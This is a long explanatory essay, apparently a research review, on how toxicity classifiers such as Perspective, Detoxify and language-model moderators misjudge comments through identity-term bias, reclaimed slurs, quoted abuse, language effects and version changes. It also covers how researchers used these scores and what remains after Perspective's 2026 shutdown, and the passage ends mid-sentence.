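The main problem was the word "you", because Claude Haiku 5.5 seems to treat addressing someone as a sign of attacking them. It labelled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among posts that human annotators considered harmless, it flagged 12 percent of those without "you", "your" or similar words, and 51 percent of those with four or more. For a single human annotator, the rate rose only from 6 to 10 percent.

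Showing Haiku the previous comment made one of its errors worse, although it should help by showing that the writer is answering somebody. Haiku wrongly rated replies deeper in a thread as more toxic because they contain more "you"s. Among replies, this error was 1.29 percentage points per level without the previous comment and 1.59 with it. In a separate test without the previous comment, telling Haiku that addressing someone isn't toxic in itself also increased the error.

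Context also had opposite effects on how human annotators and Haiku judged replies to toxic comments. Without context, human annotators called these replies toxic 2.48 times as often as other replies. The ratio was 3.36 for the annotators in the study by Xenos and colleagues, who saw the previous comment, but that figure is imprecise because they called only about 120 replies toxic. On the same replies, Haiku's ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.24 when context was added. Yue's explanation is that models rate a toxic reply as less toxic when it appears next to another toxic comment. A site that replaces its annotators with a model therefore can't assume that context will affect the model's judgements as it would affect theirs.

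### How far effect and intention can be separated

Even when a question about a comment's effect doesn't mention intention, it is hard to stop people from thinking about it. In *Content Moderation in Online Platforms*, Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2024) themselves marked inappropriate words in Reddit conversations. Two of them marked words regardless of context and agreed well (kappa 0.81). The third considered whether the words were meant to offend, and agreed less with the other two (0.59 and 0.57).

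Even this gap is smaller than it looks, because the third annotator tended to mark longer phrases. If overlapping marks count as agreement, the two strict annotators agreed 83 percent of the time, and each agreed with the third 77 percent of the time. Only one person used the looser rule, so personal habit could explain the remaining difference. Still, the strict rule worked because it was about vocabulary, and readers can recognise a swear word without imagining its author. Most people have to imagine the author to decide whether "losers" would drive them away.

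Researchers can't remove the guess about the author from such a judgement, but they can control it. They could ask annotators whether they would leave if the writer was hostile, and then whether they would leave if the writer was joking with friends, much as Chance and colleagues did with group membership. The answers would provide estimates of a and b in the formula for the "losers" comment. A site could act on the words alone when a and b are close, as they might be for a detailed threat. When they are far apart, a moderator would need to see the discussion, because no score based only on the text can be right for both strangers and friends.

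## What classifiers learn from labels based on readers' reactions

A classifier learns only from a comment's text and its label, whereas an annotator who reads "haha you guys are a bunch of losers" can at least imagine who wrote it and why. The data doesn't record who wrote the comment, whom it was aimed at or what it was for, so the classifier can infer these facts only when the wording indicates them. Otherwise it learns which words tend to appear in comments that people reacted badly to.

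That is good enough for "idiot", which is nearly always an insult, but it fails for words that some people use as insults and others use to describe themselves.

### How "gay" came to raise the score

Jiang and Vosoughi (2020), in *Not Judging a User by Their Cover*, list scores that Perspective gave to simple sentences in August 2017:

| Sentence | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| I am a man | 0.20 |
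| I am a woman | 0.42 |
| I am a gay man | 0.57 |
| I am a white man | 0.66 |
| I am a black man | 0.80 |
| I am a gay black woman | 0.87 |

These are errors by Jigsaw's own standard, because a score of 0.87 is supposed to mean almost nine in ten readers would find the sentence toxic. When journalists noticed the errors, Jigsaw replied that Perspective was an early-stage technology that would improve (Roberts, 2017, *Google's Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias*). A person familiar with Jigsaw told Roberts that comments containing such phrases often also contained swearing or other offensive language.

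Jigsaw's researchers put numbers on this. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained classifiers on 127,820 Wikipedia comments with toxicity labels. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments. In a test set from the same data, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a comment containing "gay" is toxic is therefore about

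0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A direct count in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) agrees. Of 868 comments containing the word, 57.4 percent were toxic.

The same figures imply that a toxic comment was about 13 times as likely as a harmless one to contain "gay". Suppose a very simple classifier treats each word as a separate piece of evidence and gives "I am a man" a score of 0.04. Adding "gay" multiplies the odds of toxicity by 13, from 0.04/0.96 to about 0.54, which raises the score to 0.35. The word would multiply the odds by the same factor in any other comment, including one that defends gay people.

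A neural network can do better in principle, because it can learn that a word's effect depends on the words around it. But it needs examples of harmless uses, and the data had only about 370 for "gay". Dixon and colleagues explain that with so few, training did not correct the network's tendency to treat the word itself as toxic.

The annotators needn't have done anything wrong. In a later training exercise about this problem, summarised by Jiang and Vosoughi, Jigsaw said that most labels for comments with identity terms were correct in context, but that the data lacked harmless examples of those terms. Labels for malicious intent would have had the same problem, since most people who wrote "gay" in those toxic comments presumably meant harm.

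The team's choice of comments probably made the problem worse. For the personal attack labels, it had added many comments by blocked users, and only 0.9 percent of the comments in its random sample were attacks. If toxic comments had been that rare in the training data but still 13 times as likely as others to contain "gay", only about one in ten comments with the word would have been toxic.

### Adding harmless examples

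Dixon and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance by adding non-toxic examples. They listed 51 identity terms and added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the terms most disproportionately found in toxic comments. They assumed that encyclopedia text is civil, and a check of 1,000 passages found 99.5 percent harmless. For each term, they added enough passages to bring its share of toxic comments down to the average. They balanced comments of different lengths separately because short comments were more often toxic. Based on the published word frequencies, "gay" alone would have needed about two thirds of the new passages.

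To test the result, they put identity terms into templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [identity]". This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They then added up the absolute differences between each term's false alarm rate and the rate for the whole set. A total of zero would mean that the classifier had the same false alarm rate for every term.

The extra passages reduced this total by 29 percent, leaving most of the gap in place. Adding 4,620 random Wikipedia passages increased the total slightly, so the improvement didn't come just from having more data. The classifier still ranked ordinary comments about as well as before, with an AUC of 0.959 compared with 0.960. The method works only for words that someone thought to list, and it doesn't give the classifier any information about who is speaking.

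Borkan and colleagues then checked whether the remedy had worked in Perspective itself. They compared its first toxicity model with the sixth, which used the remedy. One of their metrics is designed to catch the "I am a gay man" error:

BPSN AUC = AUC(D⁺ + G⁻)

BPSN stands for "background positive, subgroup negative". D⁺ is the set of toxic comments that don't mention a given group, and G⁻ is the set of harmless comments that do. The metric is the chance that a random comment from G⁻ scores lower than a random comment from D⁺, as it should. Suppose three harmless comments about gay people score 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7, and two toxic comments about other things score 0.5 and 0.8. Four of the six pairs are in the right order, so the metric is 0.67.

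On the template sentences, the results were:

| Term | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

With the first model, a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" was more likely than not to score higher for toxicity than a toxic sentence about somebody else. The sixth model did much better on this comparison. But by another metric, a harmless sentence containing "gay" still scored higher than a random harmless sentence about 97 percent of the time, down from 98 percent.

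Even the first model could rank sentences within a group. Among those containing "gay", it scored toxic sentences above harmless ones 98 percent of the time. It could distinguish "I hate all gay people" from "Gay people are just like everyone else", but scored both too high.

Template sentences are easy, so Borkan and colleagues also used real ones. They had crowdworkers mark which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of the 1.8 million Civil Comments posts. People can recognise that a post about same-sex marriage concerns gay people even if it contains none of the listed words. The share of toxic posts again varied a great deal:

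| Group mentioned | Toxic posts |
|---|---|
| All posts, whether or not they mention a group | 8.0% |
| Women | 13.7% |
| Men | 15.0% |
| Transgender people | 21.3% |
| Heterosexual people | 22.8% |
| Gay or lesbian people | 28.4% |

The imbalance therefore also occurs outside Wikipedia. The figure for heterosexual people suggests that a comment's topic matters as well as the group it mentions, perhaps because people mostly mention heterosexuality when they argue about sexual orientation.

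On these posts, the sixth model was clearly fairer than the first for short comments, for which Jigsaw had added the most text. Fairness changed much less across comments of all lengths. Scores for short comments about Black and Asian people didn't improve, and Jigsaw had added no text for those groups.

Some of the labels are wrong, although everything above assumes they are right. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, most control annotators labeled a sympathetic remark about gay relatives as toxic. If such mistakes are common, they account for part of the 28.4 percent, and a classifier that copied them would score higher on the metrics.

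### Reclaimed slurs and quoted abuse

*HateCheck* (2020) contains 3,728 short sentences in 29 groups, each of which tests one skill. It tested Perspective's identity attack score in December 2020, with a threshold of 0.5. It also tested two versions of BERT, a language model, each trained on a different set of tweets with labels for hate speech. On harmless sentences, the shares of correct answers included:

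| Harmless sentences | Perspective | BERT, first set | BERT, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing that attacks nobody | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Neutral mentions ("I live with two [identity]") | 84.1% | 20.6% | 58.7% |
| Praise ("I love [identity]") | 54.0% | 21.7% | 52.9% |
| Slurs that a group uses for itself | 28.4% | 39.5% | 33.3% |
| Criticism that quotes hate speech | 15.6% | 26.6% | 32.9% |
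| Denials ("No [identity] deserves to die") | 3.8% | 12.8% | 12.0% |

None of these three classifiers was meant to predict whether readers would leave. Perspective's identity attack score is supposed to depend on the target, and the tweets were labeled for hate. Yet all three failed on reclaimed slurs, quotations and denials, so Jigsaw's definition of toxicity can't be the main reason for such failures.

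Perspective misclassified all 51 sentences with a reclaimed n-word or f-word. Its only correct answers on reclaimed slurs were for sentences with "queer" or the b-word. It seems to have classified sentences with reclaimed slurs by the slur alone, although it had learned to take the rest of the sentence into account with ordinary swearing.

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) draws on research into "mock impoliteness", the playful insults that LGBTQ people use to cope with hostility. Perspective systematically overrated the toxicity of such speech. Two drag queens who trade insults may be strengthening a friendship, but the classifier scores only their words, which a homophobe might also use.

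Jigsaw's definition doesn't specify whether the reaction of a commenter's friends or that of a stranger should count. A definition based on intent would avoid that question, but the classifier would still need information about who wrote the comment.

With quoted abuse, by contrast, the text often shows whether the writer endorses it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) apply the distinction between use and mention from the philosophy of language. Someone who writes "Jews are born greedy" *uses* the words to make a claim, while someone who writes that this charge "arises from medieval stereotypes" *mentions* the claim in order to reject it. Counterspeech, which answers or condemns abuse, often has to mention that abuse.

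In a test on hateful statements and replies written by experts, Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20 percent of the replies, give or take 7.5 points, and missed 37 percent of the hateful statements. An error rate of 20 percent on replies is bad, but far better than the 84 percent of quotations it got wrong in *HateCheck*. The two tests used different scores, and the sentences in *HateCheck* are very short, with blunt quotations such as one calling a group "scum". A long, calm reply gives a classifier more harmless words to weigh against the hateful ones.

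The language model GPT-4 wrongly flagged 8.9 percent of the replies. This fell to 1.6 percent when Gligorić and colleagues explained the distinction in the prompt, gave examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The share of hateful statements it detected fell only from 80 to 78 percent. GPT-4 was given the same text as Perspective and no extra information about the writers, so missing context can't explain most of Perspective's errors on these replies. Perspective needed better training examples, a more capable model or both.

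Mihaljević and Steffen (2023), in *How toxic is antisemitism?*, scored about 3,600 German posts from Telegram and Twitter, of which 19 percent expressed or discussed antisemitism. On every attribute the study examined except threats, posts that criticised antisemitism had higher median scores than posts that endorsed it. In one pair of examples, the critical post scored above 0.9 for identity attack, while the antisemitic post scored below 0.2 on every attribute.

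The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the critical posts came mostly from Twitter and the antisemitic ones mostly from Telegram, and the Twitter posts scored higher in general. Many of the critical posts were also about people who compared pandemic rules to Nazi persecution, so they probably mentioned Nazis and the Holocaust more often. Those mentions are also the likely cause of the error, because a classifier that raises its score for such words will penalise posts that use them to criticise antisemitism.

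### Swearing, whatever the intent

Detoxify is a classifier trained on Jigsaw's labels. According to a warning in its documentation, quoted by Hartmann and colleagues, it marks profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". It would therefore probably give "Fucking brilliant idea, Tom!" a high toxicity score, even though the comment is praise.

The labels seem partly responsible for this fault. In *HateCheck*, Perspective's identity attack score classified 98 percent of the harmless swearing correctly. Its toxicity score handles such swearing much less well, as Kumar and colleagues found with "Holy shit, you are perfect!" Both scores come from the text alone. But annotators have no reason to label mere swearing an identity attack, while some will call it rude and therefore toxic.

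The people surveyed didn't mind the compliment, however, so a classifier that predicted their reactions correctly would have given it a low score. Most swear words in the training data probably appeared alongside insults, and the classifier then scored the exceptions too high, as it did with "gay".

A more recent test found similar errors. Maiorova and Hadi P (2025) ran Detoxify on about 337,000 comments under political TikTok videos. A comment that angrily complained about both American parties and included "What the HELL are you people afraid of" scored 0.9. "They would only be deporting brown, black, and gay people" scored 0.7, though the commenter seems to be criticising the deportations. "If she were able to read she could have prepared better" scored 0.0005.

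Maiorova and Hadi P selected these examples, so the examples don't show how often Detoxify errs. They also define toxicity as deliberate provocation. A high score for sincere anger is a mistake under that definition, but it may be correct under Jigsaw's if the anger would drive readers away. The score of 0.0005 for a plain insult is hard to defend under either definition.

### Hostility without hostile words

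The insult about reading contains no rude word, so a classifier that relies on vocabulary will miss it. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured how often classifiers miss such comments. Between March and August 2024, they sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective. One of their four datasets, ToxiGen, consists largely of machine-written statements that are hateful without using slurs, such as a claim that people's worth depends on how much melanin their skin has.

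| Dataset | Hateful or toxic texts that Perspective missed | Harmless texts that it flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (implicit, mostly machine-written) | 75.4% | 1.2% | 0.829 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus (implicit, written by people) | 55.0% | 21.8% | 0.739 |
| Civil Comments (explicit) | 20.9% | 3.3% | 0.972 |

Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, more than any other service. But its AUC of 0.829 shows that it usually scored hateful statements higher than harmless ones, even though most hateful statements scored below the threshold. A lower threshold would catch more of them but also produce more false alarms. OpenAI's service missed only 33 percent and wrongly flagged 5.6 percent, so the text contained enough information to do much better.

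To find out which words caused the errors, the audit masked individual words and recorded how the scores changed. Positive words such as "lucky", "protect" and "greatest" were among those that lowered Perspective's scores on hateful ToxiGen statements. This is the reverse of the "gay" problem, since insults rarely contain such positive words.

In principle, labels based on readers' reactions should be good at capturing polite hostility. "Perhaps your family would feel more at home in another country" has no rude words, but an annotator can report that it would make her leave the discussion. A classifier still has trouble learning from her answer, because polite insults vary in wording and few of the words recur often enough to form a pattern.

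Sometimes the annotators miss the hostility too. Mihaljević and Steffen found a post in Jigsaw's data that calls people "occultist blood suckers" and says "zionists" wanted a third world war. Fifty-four crowdworkers judged it, and its average toxicity was only 0.33. Readers who know the old myth that Jews drink blood would recognise the antisemitism, but most people might see only a strange rant. The score may therefore be an accurate measure of how the average reader reacts. If so, the fault lies in the definition, or at least in the decision to ask general readers, and a classifier that predicted these labels more accurately would still give the post a low score.

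Among the German posts, coded antisemitism also scored lower than explicit antisemitism. Depending on the attribute, the median score was 0.29 to 0.53 for coded posts and 0.56 to 0.83 for explicit ones.

### Why German scored higher

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that Perspective scores text as more toxic when it is in German. Tweets from Germany, Austria and Switzerland had a median toxicity score of 0.075, compared with 0.023 for other European countries. To test whether German speakers were simply ruder, the team machine-translated German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English, and the median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012.

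Italian tweets scored about the same before and after machine translation into English, which suggests that translation did not soften rude language much. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, although encyclopedia entries are unlikely to make people leave a discussion.

A classifier that works normally rarely repeats exact scores, but ten values accounted for more than 10 percent of Perspective's scores for tweets from the German-speaking countries. Nogara and colleagues looked for words or characters that might explain these spikes and found none. They suspect an error in the model, which they couldn't inspect. Neither Jigsaw's definition nor missing context would explain why unrelated tweets got exactly the same score.

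Because of this error, a site with a removal threshold of 0.7 would have removed about ten times as many of these tweets in German as in English translation. The bias also most affected the high scores, which are the ones moderators act on.

Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 review cites an error in the other direction, in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. A site with readers in several countries therefore couldn't safely use one threshold for all of them.

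### Which errors the definition explains

The cleanest way to isolate the definition's effect would be to ask one group of annotators how readers would react to a set of comments, and ask a similar group what the writers of the same comments were trying to do. Researchers could then train the same model on each set of answers and compare the errors. None of these studies did that, so the best evidence comes from classifiers and datasets that use other definitions.

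This evidence suggests that the definition is not the main cause of the identity-term problem. The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues used HateXplain, a dataset of posts labelled for hate speech. In that dataset, 85 percent of the sentences containing neutral words for minority groups were labelled "hate speech". A classifier trained on them could easily learn to treat those words as signs of hate, even if no annotator had been asked whether a comment would make people leave a discussion. In *HateCheck*, two BERT models with the same architecture correctly classified 21 percent and 59 percent of neutral mentions, a difference that must come mainly from their training data.

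The definition does more harm through what it leaves out of the labels. A single toxicity label gives the same number to a comment that abuses someone and to one that upsets readers by quoting the abuse. A classifier might have learned the difference from the text if it had been trained on separate labels for quoted attacks, like those *Ex Machina* collected but did not use. Reclaimed slurs would have been harder to recognise, because words like "my" or "we" only sometimes show that the commenter belongs to the group the slur targets.

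Other faults come from how Jigsaw built and ran the service. According to the 2026 review, Perspective read only the first 501 characters of a comment, so an insult at the end of a long comment didn't raise its score. The review also points out that Jigsaw didn't document who its annotators were. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the higher scores for African American English come from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments.

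Some of these faults shrank over time. When Jiang and Vosoughi repeated their test in 2020, they found clear improvements on the original sentences, but many errors remained. By 2024, neutral sentences that named a group made up 6 percent of Perspective's false alarms in the audit's hand-checked sample, compared with 27 percent for Microsoft's service. Across the industry, however, replacing a majority term with "gay" still raised scores by an average of 0.24.

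Progress was slower where the correct label depended on how a word was used in the sentence. In the same sample, the examiners attributed 23 percent of Perspective's false alarms to wrongly penalised slurs and another 9 percent to counterspeech. But they also judged that 13 percent of the supposed false alarms were hate speech, so some of the errors were in the datasets' labels.

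## Using the score outside comment sections

Jigsaw built Perspective for comment sections, but researchers also used it to score television transcripts, politicians' tweets and text written by language models. In some of these settings, there is no discussion to leave. Jigsaw didn't ask its annotators to predict whether a viewer would change the channel or a voter would unfollow a senator.

### What 241 papers did with Perspective

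For their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases, followed up some citations and found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. One of them sorted the papers by hand:

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing Perspective as a classifier | 83 |
| Evaluating what language models write | 61 |
| Measuring online discourse in social science | 50 |
| Filtering the text that language models learn from | 29 |
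| Criticising Perspective | 18 |

140 papers used Perspective as a measuring instrument, and 90 of those concerned language models. The search probably missed more social science than computer science, because half of its initial records came from a library of papers on language processing.

Some papers used the toxicity score to measure toxic language, as Jigsaw intended. Others used a sub-attribute, such as identity attack, to measure hate speech, and usually noted that the two differ. Hartmann and colleagues object most to papers that used the toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of a language model without mentioning any difference. Checking the scores against people's judgements of whatever the researcher wants to measure is more useful than noting a difference, which doesn't by itself make a score valid. Several political scientists have done this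 check.

### Politicians' tweets

In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter*, Frimer, Aujla and colleagues (2022) make a good case for using the score outside comment sections. They ran Perspective on 1.3 million tweets that members of the US Congress wrote between 2009 and 2019. The average score rose 23 percent, from 11.8 to 14.5 on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores correlated at 0.63 with human ratings of incivility, and only slightly less strongly for Republican raters than for Democratic ones. Three other measures, of hate speech, uncivil words and swearing, generally supported the finding of a rise.

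Frimer and colleagues define incivility as impolite language that observers typically find rude or disrespectful. This keeps the rudeness criterion in Jigsaw's definition but drops the requirement that a comment be likely to make people leave a discussion. It is also close to what Jigsaw's later annotators labelled, since their instructions let them call a comment toxic for rudeness alone. Dropping the requirement was sensible because uncivil tweets tended to get more likes and retweets. Some readers may have unfollowed the politicians in disgust, but the data can't show that.

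*Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) keeps the whole definition, including the part about leaving a discussion, and argues from it that a toxicity classifier should be able to recognise political incivility. This argument depends only on the word "rude". The paper uses Detoxify with a threshold of 0.82, chosen by reading posts, and counts 0.8 percent of legislators' tweets as uncivil.

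Gervais, Dye and Chin (2025) got a much worse result in *Incivility or Invalidity?*, according to Hartmann and colleagues. They compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human coding of political incivility. Their measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil) with recall (the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

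The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. A classifier would get this result if, for example, it found half of the uncivil tweets but three quarters of the tweets it flagged were civil.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the correlation of 0.63. A threshold of 0 flags every tweet, so recall is 1 and precision is p, the share of tweets that are uncivil. F1 is then 2p / (1 + p). Since no threshold gave an F1 above 0.33, p can't have been more than about 20 percent. If uncivil tweets are rare, a classifier can rank tweets fairly well and still produce mostly false alarms. The coders may also have understood incivility differently from Frimer's raters. Even so, the score performs too badly for researchers to rely on it to identify or count uncivil tweets.

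Errors in the score matter less in averages, because a constant error doesn't affect a trend. Averages can still mislead if the error changes with the subject, as happened when a team tried Perspective on the news.

### Three news programmes

Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, collected 51 transcripts from February 2019 of PBS NewsHour, The Rachel Maddow Show on MSNBC and Hannity on Fox News. They chose 219 passages of about 200 words, deliberately including many uncivil ones. Two people rated each passage from 1 to 10 on whether its tone was rude, hostile, quarrelsome and agitated. The averages were:

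| Programme | Human rating of incivility (1 to 10) | Perspective score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | 7.09 | 0.33 |
| MSNBC | 4.97 | 0.15 |
| PBS | 3.87 | 0.17 |

The raters and Perspective both put Fox first. But Perspective scored PBS as significantly more toxic than MSNBC, while the raters found PBS clearly more civil. The choice of passages can't explain this disagreement, since the raters and Perspective judged the same ones.

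Sarcasm was part of the trouble. One MSNBC passage mocked the president for proposing Fourth of July fireworks in Washington, as if he had invented them. People rated the passage 7.63 for incivility, while Perspective scored it 0.10. Fox's incivility was easier to detect because it involved more name-calling, as incivility in online comments does.

The other part was vocabulary. Hede and colleagues took 2,671 words from the programmes and put each into five neutral sentences, such as "They whispered WORD to themselves." Harmless words including "Muslim", "killed" and "brain" pushed at least one sentence to a score of 0.5 or above. Another 325 harmless words, including "Trump", "Democrats", "Republicans", "she" and "toddler", never did so but raised the average score noticeably.

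These smaller errors hardly matter to a moderator looking for the worst comments, but they distort averages, because a programme that reports soberly on wars and elections uses such words all the time.

Politicians' names could also affect the trend in Congress. Members presumably wrote "Trump" far more often in 2019 than in 2009, so some of the increase may come from the name rather than from rudeness. "Obama" is also on the list, which may offset part of this. The increase in swearing is harder to attribute to names.

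Hede's study shows that Perspective is a poor measure of incivility on the news, but not whether it predicts that viewers will switch off. Nobody asked the raters whether they would have done so, and a Hannity fan might enjoy the passages they considered most hostile.

### Checking one classifier against another

Researchers often check Perspective's scores against those of a second classifier, which is cheaper than hiring people to rate the text. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that Perspective's scores for tweets had a correlation of 0.85 with Detoxify's and 0.72 with those of OpenAI's moderation service. The 0.85 correlation is weak evidence that either classifier is accurate, because Detoxify was trained on labels from Jigsaw, which developed Perspective.

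*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) uses the language model GPT-4.1 as its main instrument and Perspective as a check. Both showed similar differences between parties. But Perspective showed no rise over time, and it reversed the relationship between incivility and a country's level of democracy. The paper attributes this to Perspective's inconsistency over time and its poor coverage of languages other than English. That may well be right, but the check still supports the findings about parties and not the rise claimed in the title.

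Motte also combined the two approaches in a study of all tweets by members of Congress from June 2017 to December 2022. The main measure was Perspective's toxicity score, and the second was a language model with a custom definition of toxicity that covers uncivil political speech and excludes respectful criticism. Researchers still relied on Perspective in its last year. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used a language model to classify the politics of posts on X during the 2024 presidential election, but used Perspective to score the posts' toxicity.

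### Scoring what language models write

A language model can continue an innocent sentence with an insult. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test that became the usual way for developers to measure how often their models do this. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) describes how the test works. Gehman's team took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, with 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale, and split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. To test a model, researchers have it write 25 continuations of a prompt and score them with Perspective.

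They then calculate two main figures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores above 0.5.

Both figures concentrate on the worst case, which makes sense if a single vile sentence can do harm. They also concentrate on the classifier's worst mistakes. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but Perspective wrongly flags 1 percent of its continuations. If the mistakes are independent, the model's toxicity probability is

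1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.22

A perfectly polite model would appear to produce something toxic for more than a fifth of the prompts.

The phrase "leave a discussion" is also hard to interpret here, because the test uses half-sentences from the web and a classifier scores the model's continuations without any person reading them. The score estimates how annotators would have labelled a continuation if somebody had posted it as a comment.

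### When a machine is the author

According to *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022), text written by a language model can harm its reader, its subject (whoever the text is about), its apparent author or society in general.

Suppose an email program offers to finish your message to a colleague and adds a sneer about a third person. The colleague, who is the reader, may stop replying. The third person, who is the subject, could be harmed without ever seeing the email. People will also think you wrote the sneer. Jigsaw's definition covers only the effect on the reader. Rauh and colleagues found that most tests of language models were concerned with harm to the subject, so researchers who use Perspective for such tests are measuring harm to the reader when they should be measuring harm to the subject.

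The definition suits a chatbot better, because the chatbot addresses the reader directly in a conversation, and she can leave by closing the window. Defining toxicity by its effect also helps here, since nobody has to settle whether a program can mean harm.

But people may react differently to a machine. Rauh and colleagues point out that readers interpret a text partly by what they believe about its author, and that norms for machines are still unsettled. A gay man may use a slur for himself among friends, but readers may not accept the same word from a chatbot that claims to be gay, because it doesn't belong to the group. "You're an idiot" might hurt less from a program than from a neighbour, or it might be more alarming. Jigsaw's annotators judged comments written by people, so we can't tell which from their answers.

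False alarms also have different effects. A site that hides a harmless comment silences the person who wrote it, which is a reason to set a high threshold. If a filter deletes a harmless sentence from a chatbot's answer, the answer may be less useful, but nobody is silenced. Rauh and colleagues also note that what is acceptable depends on the application. A model that summarises a news article may need to repeat a threat that would be shocking from a customer service chatbot.

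### Filtering and grading with the same tool

Developers also used Perspective to filter training data, scoring text before they trained a model on it and discarding whatever scored too high. Google and DeepMind have reported doing this, according to Hartmann and colleagues, who cite *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) among their examples.

The filter inherits the classifier's biases, so it removes too much African American English, too much writing by and about LGBTQ people, and too many reclaimed slurs. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Xu, Pathak and colleagues titled "Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices". A model trained on less of a community's language will be worse at understanding and writing it.

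Suppose a filter for a language model's training data has the error rates that Sap and colleagues found for one of their classifiers, and so discards 46 percent of the harmless text in African American English and 9 percent of other harmless text. If the dialect made up 2 percent of the harmless text before filtering, it would make up 1.2 percent afterwards. A comment section can restore a harmless comment when the writer complains, but people are unlikely to find out that a filter has kept their writing out of a model's training data.

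The problem gets harder to see if developers then use Perspective to grade the model. Here is an invented example, in which a developer trains one model on everything and another on filtered text, and collects 100 sentences from each:

| Sentences | Does Perspective flag them? | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude insults | Yes | 4 | 1 |
| Polite insults | No | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless sentences about gay people | Yes | 3 | 0 |
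| Other harmless sentences | No | 89 | 95 |
| **Toxic according to Perspective** | | **7** | **1** |
| **Actual insults** | | **8** | **5** |

Filtering has reduced toxicity by 86 percent as measured by Perspective, but the number of insults has fallen by only 38 percent, because politely worded insults passed both the filter and the grading. The filtered model has also stopped mentioning gay people, which lowers its measured toxicity.

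People reading the same 200 sentences would notice both problems, so the remedy is to grade with something other than the filter. According to Hartmann and colleagues, some researchers also trained new toxicity classifiers on Perspective's scores and then tested them against Perspective. A classifier that copied Perspective's mistakes would do well on such a test. Hartmann and colleagues say their review rests on qualitative evidence, so it is unknown how much damage this circularity has done.

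### The scores that changed without notice

Perspective's users couldn't select a version. Jigsaw retrained it from time to time and said that it couldn't announce every update. Pozzobon and colleagues tested how this affected research by rescoring the unchanged text of *RealToxicityPrompts* in February 2023.

In 2020, 21,744 prompts counted as toxic, but only 11,676 did when rescored. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as a 49 percent drop, though these counts give 46 percent. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to harmless, and 232 changed the other way. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had scored at least 0.75, only about 5,000 still did.

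Jigsaw had changed how it measured toxicity but kept essentially the same definition. The newer scores may well have been better, since Jigsaw had been trying to reduce false alarms for years. The change caused problems because researchers compared new scores with old ones.

UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2 percent. When Perspective rescored the same text a few months later, the figure was 23.6 percent. A rival method that gets 28 percent now would look better than the published figure, but it would be worse than UDDIA if both were scored on the same day.

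The updates also affected HELM, a public ranking of language models, which scored each model's output when the model was added and kept that score. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in April 2023, the share of output rated toxic changed for 13 of the 37 models, and 24 models changed rank. One of OpenAI's older models moved from 35th place to 23rd. The least toxic models kept roughly their old places, so the old ranking would not have badly misled someone choosing among them.

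While Perspective was running, researchers could easily account for changes to its classifier by publishing the text their models produced, recording the date of scoring, and scoring everything again before making a comparison. A political scientist who scored tweets by members of Congress as they came in, year by year, would have needed to do the same. Otherwise, a classifier update that lowered scores could have been mistaken for a drop in the toxicity of the tweets.

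### What remains after December 31, 2026

After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to use it to score old and new text together. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access after February 2026 and is offering no direct help with moving to another service. It explains that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen.

Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets through Perspective, including Civil Comments and *RealToxicityPrompts*, to preserve as many scores as they could. They published scores for 5.9 million texts. Each record has the toxicity score, five sub-attribute scores and the time of the query, which is the closest available substitute for a version number.

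Developers can use this archive to check how closely a new classifier's scores match Perspective's. Where the old scores survive, as they do for *RealToxicityPrompts*, researchers can also study how Perspective changed. But the archive contains only the 2026 scores, so researchers can't use it to reproduce a result from 2019, and it doesn't cover texts that nobody scored in time. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines, which would solve more of the problem.

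The possible successors don't all measure the same thing:

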